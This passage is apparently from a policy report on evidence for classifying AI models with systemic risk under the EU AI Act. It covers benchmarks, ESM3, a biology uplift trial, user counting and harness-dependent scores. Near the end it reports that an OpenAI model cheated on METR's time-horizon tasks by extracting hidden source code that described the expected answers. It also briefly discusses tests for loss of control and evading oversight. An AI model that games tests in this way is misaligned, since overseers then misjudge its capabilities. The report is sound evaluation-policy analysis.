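ADeLe requires a model's result on every question, whereas the principal-component method and the Epoch index use only its average score on each benchmark. Running a test already produces the per-question results, so keeping them takes providers little extra work. If the AI Office collected them, it could remove questions later found to be faulty and recalculate the score without retesting the model. After the SWE-bench Verified audit, for example, it could have dropped the flawed problems from every model's result, including those of models no longer available to test.

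## Evidence on dangerous capabilities, autonomy and unusual data types

A general capability score is an average, so a single dangerous ability may barely change it. Suppose the AI Office added a test of offensive cyber skills to the six benchmarks in the JRC basket and weighted all seven equally. A model that scored two standard deviations above the mean on the cyber test and at the mean on the others would average less than 0.3 standard deviations above the mean across the seven tests. Without the cyber test, its cyber skills might not affect the score at all.

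Criteria (d) and (e) of Annex XIII allow the Commission to consider narrower evidence. Criterion (d) covers data types such as biological sequences, and criterion (e) covers evaluations, including those of autonomy, adaptability and tool use.

### Data types, autonomy and tools

A provider can easily list a model's inputs and outputs, but the list may not show which specialised kinds of data the model can handle. Scientists write protein and DNA sequences as strings of letters, so a language model may be able to read and produce them even if its documentation mentions only text. For criterion (d), the AI Office would also need to know whether the training data included large collections of such sequences, and how well the model handles them compared with the best specialised models.

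The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) cites METR's early finding that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In six months, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 at the older rate and four at the newer one, so a cut-off expressed in hours would need frequent revision. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is least reliable for the most autonomous models.

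Autonomy also depends on tools. A model on its own only produces output. It can act only when a developer connects it to a browser, a command line or laboratory software, so the same model may be highly autonomous in one product and not in another. Providers should report test results with and without tools, and state which tools they trained the model to use.

Adaptability is easier to measure if every model gets the same amount of further training. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three sizes of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, for 1,000 steps. The small, medium and large versions then solved 14.2%, 33.7% and 44.6% of a set of difficult design tasks, and each did better than before fine-tuning. A task counted as solved if at least one of 128 attempts succeeded. The percentages would have been lower with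 fewer attempts, so the AI Office should ask for the number of attempts along with the result. Comparing results for one attempt and for many would also give it some evidence on scalability, which the Annex does not define.

### Adding a safety trigger

Vanschoren's report, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes classifying models with two triggers. The capability trigger uses a basket of general benchmarks like the one in the previous section. The safety trigger is meant to catch models that are not among the strongest overall but could still cause serious harm. It uses safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful abilities and behaviour, such as helping with a cyber-attack or deceiving a user.

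Detailed safety tests are expensive, so Vanschoren divides testing into two tiers. In the first, every general-purpose model is given cheap capability tests and some short tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which might use simulated conversations. The results determine which models get the second tier, detailed tests for particular risks.

| Result of the first tier | What happens next |
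|---|---|
| Capability above the threshold | Detailed safety tests |
| Capability below the threshold, but intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure | Detailed safety tests |
| Capability below the threshold, with a red flag for manipulation or loss of control | No exemption, so presumably detailed safety tests |
| Capability below the threshold, no red flag and no high-risk field | Normally no further tests |

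The study leaves the thresholds to a group of experts. It also doesn't make clear how the two triggers produce a final classification. Vanschoren recommends basing it on "a combination" of capabilities and harmful tendencies, which could mean that a model needs both or that either is enough. Requiring both would defeat the purpose of the safety trigger, since a model with modest general ability would never qualify. It would also conflict with Article 51(1)(a), under which high-impact capabilities are sufficient by themselves. Treating either as enough fits the Act better, but the Commission would have to designate any model that meets only the safety trigger, and would still have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

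The tiers also leave a gap for models that are unusually good at biology or hacking but mediocre at everything else. Such a model would fall below the capability threshold, and the short tests cover only manipulation and loss of control. Unless it was meant for a high-risk field, it would not get the detailed tests that would have revealed its dangerous skill. The AI Office could close most of this gap by adding short biology and cyber tests to the first tier and by sending any model trained on special data types directly to the second.

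Many safety benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it could carry them out. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how well models resist prompts meant to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour. According to Vanschoren, many models fail more than 10% of the time. A classification rule based on that failure rate would therefore include many models, some of which might give harmful answers that are of no practical use. A model that always refuses could be more dangerous than these if it has the knowledge and someone can remove its safeguards. For classification, the AI Office needs to test ability with refusals switched off as far as possible, and assess the strength of the safeguards separately.

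### Which risks have usable tests

The Code of Practice names four risks that providers of models with systemic risk must always assess. Vanschoren reviewed the tests for each in mid-2025, working from the third draft of the Code.

| Risk | Examples of tests | How useful they are for classification |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Meta's CyberSecEval, which covers offensive skills and autonomous attacks | Usable. Vanschoren calls the field quite mature |
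| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting | Partly usable. They measure what a model knows, not whether a person could act on its advice |
| Loss of control | METR's time horizon | Not yet enough. It measures how long a model can work alone, not whether it would evade oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to send it money | Not yet enough. Success against an AI may not carry over to people |

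Vanschoren describes the tests for loss of control and manipulation, the two risks the first tier is supposed to screen for, as at an early stage. An exemption would therefore depend partly on the least developed tests, while the more mature cyber tests would come later and only for some models. Until the tests improve, a result that shows no sign of manipulation or loss of control should carry little weight.

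Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading language models already outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. These benchmarks consist of short tasks on a computer, so they don't measure the manual skill that laboratory work requires, or whether a beginner would know what to ask the model and how to use the answer.

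### The case for designating ESM3

None of the tests in the table would work on ESM3, because it doesn't use human language. EvolutionaryScale released it in June 2024 in three sizes: 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' own account, lists medicine, biological research and clean energy as possible uses. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest model, but the other two are available only through an API.

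*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) concludes that the AI Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way, but should. The paper considers designation the easiest short-term remedy. Its argument has to establish both that ESM3 is a general-purpose model and that it poses systemic risk.

| Legal test | Argument for ESM3 | Main difficulty |
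|---|---|---|
| Can become part of many products, Article 3(63) | Other software can use its predictions to screen, rank and design proteins | Little dispute |
| Significant generality, Article 3(63) | Recital 98 mentions models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision | Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as examples, not proteins |
| Wide range of distinct tasks, Article 3(63) | It generates sequences, predicts structures, labels functions and helps to design new proteins | All of the tasks concern proteins |
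| Training compute, Annex XIII (c) | About 10^24 FLOP is below the presumption, but designation does not require 10^25 | Only the largest version used that much |
| Special data types, Annex XIII (d) | The criterion names biological sequences | The Annex applies only to general-purpose models |
| State-of-the-art ability, Annex XIII (d) and (e) | Its developers describe it as a frontier model for protein design | The description dates from 2024 |
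| Systemic risk, Article 3(65) | It could make some stages of a biological attack easier, and Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development | The link to real attacks is a judgement, not a test result |

Qureshi and colleagues use an existing model that divides a biological attack into seven steps, and they judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. According to earlier work on such chains, making several steps easier can increase the overall chance of success, even if no tool makes an attack possible by itself. This matters because an open model is also available to people with few resources.

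### Is a protein model "general-purpose"?

The most serious objection is that ESM3 may not be a general-purpose model, in which case the Commission cannot designate it however dangerous it is. The Commission's guidelines use two indicators of a general-purpose model: more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. They focus on language because people use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they state that no other type of data gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Their examples of models outside the definition include those trained specifically for chess, weather or physical systems.

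Qureshi and colleagues reply that the guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment. The Act's definition doesn't mention language or specify whether doing many tasks within one field is enough. The Commission could therefore adopt a broader reading for ESM3, but it would have to explain why it was departing from its own guidelines and where the broader reading ends. If variety within one field is enough, the definition could also cover much specialised software that the legislators probably didn't have in mind, such as weather models that forecast rain, wind and temperature for many different products.

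The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII shows that the legislators were concerned about models that handle such data. It is weaker support than it seems for the view that models other than language models can count as general-purpose, because it would still have a clear purpose if only language models counted. It would then cover a language model trained on large collections of protein or DNA sequences.

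Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3 used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest version.

| ESM3 version | Training compute | Compared with the 10^23 FLOP indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | At most 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.7% |
| 7 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 FLOP | 25% |
| 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | 10.7 times |

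The formula 6 × P × D from the earlier section on compute confirms the correction. The largest version has 98.5 billion parameters and processed about 1.8 trillion tokens, which gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues chose the open version as their main example because anyone can run it. That version is far below the guidelines' compute indicator and also does not meet the language indicator.

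### What evidence on ESM3 would show

The argument for designation combines the accessibility of the smallest ESM3 model with the compute of the largest. Qureshi and colleagues consider the core functions the same in all three sizes, but the fine-tuned small version solved only about a third as many difficult design tasks as the large one. The AI Office would therefore have to assess each version separately.

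Smaller versions of a model can also produce impressive results. In ESM3's best-known experiment, the developers designed a fluorescent protein with the medium-sized version, which took a quarter of 10^23 FLOP to train. They made and tested the designs in a laboratory, and the best one glowed about as brightly as natural proteins of its kind, although its sequence was only 58% identical to that of the nearest known one. This is good evidence that a specialised model can do remarkable things with little compute, but weak evidence about whether the model could help to make a weapon, because the protein is harmless.

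The open version also differs from the others in its training data. Its model card, *esm3-sm-open-v1*, states that the developers removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on an official US list of dangerous agents and toxins, 10.6 million sequences in all. They also removed 14% of the keywords users could use to request a protein's function.

Hayes and colleagues compared the open version, trained on filtered data, with a model trained with the same compute on unfiltered data. The open version was much less accurate at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with a correlation between predicted and measured effects of 0.17, compared with 0.28 for the unfiltered model. The correlation for other proteins was almost the same (0.45 compared with 0.46). The open version scored only slightly lower on predicting the structure of viral proteins (0.63 out of 1, compared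 with 0.66). In these tests, which came from the developers, filtering clearly reduced one relevant ability but had little effect on another.

By comparison, the evidence for the risk is limited. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, rely on ESM3's documentation and have no experimental support. They also acknowledge that the seven-step model combines major obstacles, such as getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection, into a single step. Other researchers they cite think that current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

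To designate ESM3, the Commission would therefore need more than the published documents. It would need to compare each version with the best current protein models, since a claim to be state of the art in 2024 may no longer hold. For the open version, it would also need to know whether further training could restore the abilities that filtering removed. Specialists would have to run these tests under secure conditions, and the Commission might have to keep some results confidential.

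Even strong results would not settle whether ESM3 is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues suggest revising the guidelines to include models that do a wide range of tasks within one field, or amending the Act so that the Commission can designate dangerous specialised models directly. Revising the guidelines would be quicker but less secure, because a court could reject a broad interpretation. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls, although this would not restrict the models' use within the EU.

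### What stronger evidence costs

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare their performance. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind for laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers.

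Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five laboratory tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had no instructors or written procedures, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks.

| Measure | With language models | Internet only |
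|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Access to AI did not increase completion of the core tasks, but with only nine successes in total, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%).

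Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A combined analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. Participants found the models useful for step-by-step instructions, but the models often got genetic sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

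The trial shows that high scores on biology benchmarks don't necessarily mean that a model gives beginners much practical help. A larger trial might have found an effect, so the results don't show that the models were harmless. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would require at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as each group had in this trial. The results also don't apply to experienced biologists or to models released since.

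Each participant had 39 sessions of four hours, so full attendance would have totalled nearly 24,000 hours across all participants. The results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. If the AI Office updated its safety tests every six months, as Vanschoren suggests, a trial like this would take longer than one cycle, even without counting planning and recruitment.

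The design also makes the results hard to use for classification. Participants could switch between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the trial measured the effect of access to leading models in general. To classify one model, the AI Office would need a group that used only that model, and probably another that used an older one. Otherwise it couldn't tell how much the model added to what was already available.

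Cyber tests can be much faster because they run entirely on computers, without human participants. In a network range, a model attacks a simulated organisation's network in stages. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on a 32-step range in April and May 2026. Building a range takes specialist work, but evaluators can then run each new model on it many times and record how far it gets. They can also test one model at a time, which makes the results easier to use for classification than those of the laboratory trial. A range can't show how an attack would go against a real network with people defending it.

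The AI Office could therefore require a range test for each new model suspected of having dangerous cyber skills. Human trials are too slow to run on each new model, but would be useful every year or two for checking whether high scores on the quicker biology tests correspond to real help in a laboratory. The AI Office could then adjust the weight it gives those tests.

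## Counting users and measuring reach in the EU market

Criteria (f) and (g) of Annex XIII concern how many businesses and people use a model, which cannot be measured by testing the model. Whoever runs the app, website or server through which people use the model has these figures, and that is often a different company from the model's provider. The AI Act does not require any of these companies to report user numbers routinely, so the AI Office has to work out what to ask for and whom to ask.

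### Ten thousand registered business users

Under criterion (f), the Commission presumes that a model has a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users based in the EU have access to it. The Annex doesn't specify with whom these businesses must be registered. Suppose a provider sells access to an accounting-software company, which builds the model into a product for 12,000 European firms. The provider could count one business user, its direct customer, or all 12,000 firms. Counting the firms fits the purpose of the criterion better, but the provider may not know how many there are, while it can look up the number of its own customers.

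The count also does not reflect the size of each business. A bank with 40,000 employees and a self-employed translator each count as one, and a translator who uses a personal account may not count at all. If a French subsidiary uses the model under a contract signed by its American parent company, the provider's billing records may show only an American customer.

The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on "gatekeeper" platforms, also uses the figure of 10,000. Its presumption of gatekeeper status requires at least 10,000 yearly active business users and 45 million monthly active end users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *EU court kills Meta’s Marketplace gatekeeper status but keeps Messenger* (2026). An annex to that law explains how to count both groups, and companies must reach "the best approximation possible", according to the text on Prighter. Annex XIII of the AI Act has no counting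 method, and it refers to registered businesses instead of active ones.

Meta's dispute over Facebook Marketplace shows how a company can reduce such a count. The Commission designated Marketplace under the Digital Markets Act in September 2023. Meta later removed more than 150,000 EU sellers from it, shortly before asking the Commission to lift the designation (Hirst, *Meta purged up to 200,000 Marketplace businesses to shed DMA yoke*, 2025). The Commission agreed in April 2025 because Marketplace had had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 (SCL, *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*). An AI provider might be able to reduce its count without giving up customers, by selling through cloud companies so that businesses register with them instead.

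In June 2026 the EU's General Court annulled the original Marketplace designation as well. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*, one of the main reasons was that changes to the platform in 2023 had made the Commission's method of identifying business users inadequate. The AI Office would therefore be wise to decide who counts as a business user before relying on the presumption in criterion (f).

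Criterion (g), the number of registered end-users, includes people who opened an account and never came back, but excludes people who use a chatbot every day without an account.

### Why wide use might create systemic risk

Röttger and colleagues argue that a widely used model can pose systemic risk even if it is far from the most advanced. Chat assistants influence what information people see and how it is framed. The effect on one person may be slight and gradual, but a popular model has a similar effect on millions of people.

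Their main concern is bias. For example, a model might tend to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. One such answer hardly matters, but the same slant in millions of conversations could influence public debate. A model could also reinforce gender stereotypes in creative writing, or mislead people about climate change. Any reasonably capable language model can have these faults.

Röttger and colleagues expect this kind of harm to be less severe than the harm a highly capable model could do, because wide use alone does not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they think the harm is "almost certainly" happening already. The study explains how it could occur but does not measure how much a biased model changes its users' opinions, so the evidence is stronger for the mechanism than for their near certainty that the harm is already happening.

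The argument also fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires high-impact capabilities. If Röttger and colleagues are right that the risk doesn't depend on advanced capabilities, the risk is harder to fit within that definition.

They nevertheless consider a reach criterion legally feasible, partly because Recital 110 states that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. The definition is easiest to reconcile with the broader wording of the designation route if wide use can strengthen the case for designating a fairly capable model but can't fully replace capability. Designating a weak model for its popularity alone would be much easier to challenge in court.

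It is also uncertain how much the resulting duties would help. In the third draft of the Code of Practice, which Röttger and colleagues reviewed, the four main risks all came from advanced capabilities, while discrimination and harm to democratic processes were secondary. Protecting a model's weights from theft does nothing about bias, but other duties are more flexible, and a provider could include tests for bias in the risk report it has to write.

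### How the JRC study would count people

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, meaning that they give it an input and it responds. This includes someone who types a question or uploads a document, but not someone who reads an AI-written article or whose email goes through an AI spam filter. Without this limit, almost every internet user would count towards the reach of the major models.

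The limit makes counting practical but leaves out some important uses. If an employer uses a model to sort job applications, the count includes the recruiter but not the applicants. The biased model in Hacker and colleagues' example, used in hiring, lending and content moderation, could therefore have very few users by this measure. The study also excludes risks that depend on where a model is used, such as in hospitals or the financial system.

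The unit of counting depends on how people get access to the model.

| Access | What the company counts each month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface with an account | Registered users who send the model more than N requests | A person may have several accounts |
| Chat interface without an account | Internet (IP) addresses that send it more than N requests | A person may use several addresses |
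| API | Users who make more than N requests to the model | One API user may run a product with many users of its own |

The study doesn't give a value for N, but it recommends more than one request, to exclude people who try a model once, and few enough to include casual users. It rejects counting API keys, because one customer can create many and a key isn't tied to a particular model. It also rejects public data such as downloads and search volume, which indicate popularity but not how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. Surveys would have a different problem, since most people don't know which model they're using, let alone which version.

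The proposal has two thresholds. The first, the reporting threshold, applies to each company and depends on how many people use any general-purpose model through its apps and APIs. Röttger and colleagues expect it to be in the thousands of users, which would mean hundreds of companies have to report. The second, the trigger, applies to each model and depends on its total users across all these companies. Röttger and colleagues suggest it should probably be in the millions.

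Companies above the reporting threshold would send the authority a monthly file with one row per model and separate columns for registered users, IP addresses and API users. The authority would add up the figures for each model. A company would have to keep reporting until it could show that it had dropped below the threshold.

Röttger and colleagues leave both thresholds open because little is known about how many people use each model. They suggest starting the reports several months before setting the thresholds. The authority could then set the reporting threshold to cover, for example, 90% of users or the 100 largest companies.

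A low reporting threshold matters because many small companies can together serve a large number of users. If the threshold were 5,000 users, a thousand companies with 4,000 users each could serve the same model to 4 million people without reporting any of them.

The study's trigger also differs greatly from the presumption in criterion (f). Ten thousand businesses with five users each would meet the presumption, even though they have only 50,000 users in total. The AI Office would therefore need separate counts of businesses and people.

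The largest obstacle to the proposed reporting is legal. The study uses "provider" for any company that makes a model available to users, including one that hosts or builds on someone else's model. But the AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the company that puts the model on the market. Röttger and colleagues don't address whether the Act permits the reporting they propose. For many of the companies the study counts as providers, reporting would probably have to be voluntary or require new legislation.

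### Counting one model offered in three ways

Suppose a provider offers a model through its own app, sells API access to a travel company and lets anyone download the weights. The following figures are invented and cover one month in the EU. They assume that everyone sends enough requests to count as a user.

| Where people use the model | Actual users | What the model's provider sees | What the AI Office receives |
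|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's app, with an account | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 accounts | 3,000,000 |
| Provider's app, without an account | 400,000 | 600,000 IP addresses | 600,000 |
| Travel company's chatbot, through the API | 1,200,000 | One API customer | 1 from the provider and 1,200,000 from the travel company |
| Website of a hosting company that downloaded the weights | 400,000 | At most, a download | 400,000 |
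| Internal chatbots at 300 firms that downloaded the weights, with 1,000 users each | 300,000 | At most, 300 downloads | Nothing, because each firm is below the reporting threshold |

Half a million of the travel chatbot's users also have an account on the provider's app. The model has 4.8 million users when each person is counted once. The estimate from the provider's own records is about 3.6 million, while the reports to the AI Office add up to 5.2 million.

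The reported total includes 700,000 duplicates, from 500,000 people who use both products and 200,000 extra IP addresses. It also omits the 300,000 people at the smaller firms. If the threshold were 5 million users, the reported total would exceed it, although the model's true number of users is below it.

Röttger and colleagues recognise that adding reports together counts some people twice, but they expect the effect to be negligible. In this example, duplicates equal about 15% of the true total. The real overlap could be much smaller or larger, and companies would have to match their customers' identities to measure it, which would be intrusive. The AI Office could instead treat the total as uncertain and use the largest single count, here 3 million accounts, as a cautious minimum.

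The table leaves out people who run the model on their own computers, because nobody can count them. The study treats them as too few to matter when the threshold is in the millions. That is reasonable for large models, which need expensive hardware, but less so for a model small enough to run on a phone.

### Unregistered users, location and automated agents

Counting users by IP address can give a total that is too high or too low. Someone who uses a chatbot on a phone and a home computer may appear as two users, while everyone in an office may share one address. Counting only people with accounts can leave out many users. The European Commission's list of very large online services gives LinkedIn 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits. These figures can't be added to get a total number of users, because one person can make many visits.

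Annex XIII refers only to registered users. A chatbot that millions of people use without signing in could therefore count as having no users under criterion (g). The AI Office could still treat these unregistered users as evidence of impact under criterion (f), which refers to reach in general before setting out the presumption about businesses.

Misidentifying users' locations causes a smaller error. Röttger and colleagues would restrict their count to the EU, but a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Berlin appear to be in New York. For registered users, the country where an account is usually active is a better guide than the location of a single request. Criterion (g) isn't limited to the EU, so providers should report both EU and worldwide figures.

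Automated agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make request counts a less reliable measure of how many people use a model, because an agent may send thousands of requests overnight for one person. Counting users instead avoids most of this inflation, but an API account that runs an automated process would still count as a user even if no person interacts with the model.

Agents can also make users harder for providers to count. If a company puts an agent on its customer-service line, every caller interacts directly with the model, but the provider may see only one API account. The company could count the callers if it can identify which calls the agent handled and recognise repeat callers. An agent that processes invoices may affect just as many people without interacting with any of them, and would add almost nothing to the study's measure of reach.

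### The Digital Services Act's 45-million-user rule

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission must designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about 10% of the population. Services must publish their user figures every six months, as Garot explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*. The number of users alone is enough for designation under the DSA, unlike under Annex XIII of the AI Act.

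On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the decision relied on OpenAI's own user count. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web when it answers a question.

Use of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU has grown quickly. OpenAI reported 11.2 million monthly users in October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* puts the figure at 120.4 million by October 2025, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.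 At this rate of growth, a figure can be badly out of date within six months, which supports the JRC study's proposal for monthly reports.

Monthly classification would be less sensible because a model close to the trigger could repeatedly enter and leave the class. The DSA reduces this problem by using averages and ending a designation only after a service has spent an uninterrupted year below the threshold (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The AI Office could collect figures monthly and still classify models on a six-month average.

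The DSA also covers some of the risks that concern Röttger and colleagues. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to elections, fundamental rights and other public interests. It is less clear how this duty applies to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its assessment. The designation does not cover other companies' products that use the same models, so the AI Act may be needed where a biased model reaches people mainly through those products.

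### Court rulings on disputed counts

The closest court case on counting users concerns Zalando, an online fashion shop. The DSA's platform rules apply to the items that other companies sell through Zalando, but not to Zalando's own sales. Zalando estimated from the value of those companies' sales that about 30 million people a month saw their listings, but the Commission used the site's total of more than 83 million users.

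The General Court ruled for the Commission in September 2025. Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen other companies' listings, so the Commission could treat all its users as having seen them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025). Zalando has appealed.

By analogy, if a company can't tell which of its users a particular model served, the Commission might count all of them as that model's users. But the DSA requires services to count their users and the AI Act doesn't, so holding a missing count against an AI provider would be harder to justify.

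According to Garot, the General Court also held that services can't leave people out of their user counts merely because they haven't registered, while Recital 77 of the DSA calls for excluding bots where possible. The court was not concerned about overestimates, because designation depends only on whether a service exceeds the threshold. That makes sense for a service with 150 million users, but in a closer case, such as the worked example above, an overestimate can decide the outcome.

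The Commission used data from other companies to estimate user numbers when it calculated the fees that Meta and TikTok owed under the DSA. In TikTok's case, these companies included Sensor Tower and Similarweb (General Court of the European Union's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025)). In two other rulings, the General Court accepted the use of outside estimates but annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should have set out its counting method in a delegated act (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025)). The Commission has appealed.

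These rulings interpret the DSA and don't bind the Commission when it applies the AI Act. But they suggest that adopting a general counting method in advance would be safer than introducing one in a decision about a single model. Outside estimates could help the AI Office check a provider's figures for an app, but would rarely reveal which model the app uses.

### Why a count for a service is not a count for a model

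The figure of 159.1 million covers people who used ChatGPT's search feature, whichever model answered them. It excludes people who used ChatGPT only for other purposes, and people who used the same models through other companies' products. Any one OpenAI model could therefore have more or fewer users. OpenAI warns against relying on its published average for any purpose other than the DSA.

Products that switch between models make the difference larger. Suppose a chatbot has 30 million users and sends easy questions to a small model and difficult ones to a large model. In one month, 29 million people use the small model enough to count, and 12 million use the large one. The two counts add up to 41 million, more than the chatbot's total users, because many people use both models. Each count is still correct for its own model, but it would be a mistake to attribute all 30 million users to both.

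Switching between models can also leave people uncounted. If a person counts as a user only after sending a model more than three requests, someone who sends three requests to each of three models isn't counted as a user of any of them.

Röttger and colleagues give a dated version of GPT-4o as an example of a model, as distinct from a service such as ChatGPT. Counting users separately for each version would raise a similar problem, because a provider with 6 million users could divide them equally among three versions and stay below a trigger of 5 million. The Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, which is a good reason to combine versions and count each person once.

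To get usable figures, the AI Office would have to ask each company how many different people used each model, counting all versions of a model together. Companies that run their own models can work this out from their records. A company that uses an API may know only the name of the service it connects to, and the provider may change the model behind that name. The provider would then have to state which model the name referred to on which dates, so that the AI Office could assign the company's users to the right model.

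## Checking the figures: test conditions, access, staff and cost

A benchmark score is harder to check than a user count, which a company can check against its own records. The score depends on how the evaluator ran the test as well as on the model, so two competent evaluators can get very different scores from the same model. A provider that wants to stay out of the systemic-risk class has a reason to prefer the lower score.

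### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines, among other things, what the model remembers from one move to the next.

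ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, it also kept its private reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions.

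| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

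At every level of reasoning effort, scores were at least 35 percentage points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness, and the cost was lower. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter. Even with the Standard harness, more effort did not always help, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

A score can mislead when it is reported without its harness. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage made this mistake. With both models on the Standard harness, the gap was 55 points, not 92.

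Sol's score also depends on the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but also a reasonable argument for it, because its own products use both settings.

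Both kinds of score are useful for classification. Comparing a model with the most advanced ones requires testing them all under the same conditions, which is why ARC Prize uses the Standard harness. But a common harness can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to work differently. The provider's own set-up gives a better idea of what customers can get from the model. Mixing the two kinds of score would make comparisons misleading. Astra scored 99.9% with one set-up and 62.7% with the other. If the AI Office recorded 99.9% as the level of the leading models and then received a score of 62.7% for a new one, the new model would look far behind even if it were as capable as Astra.

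### One set of results, three time horizons

Scores also depend on how evaluators treat the test results. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

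| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

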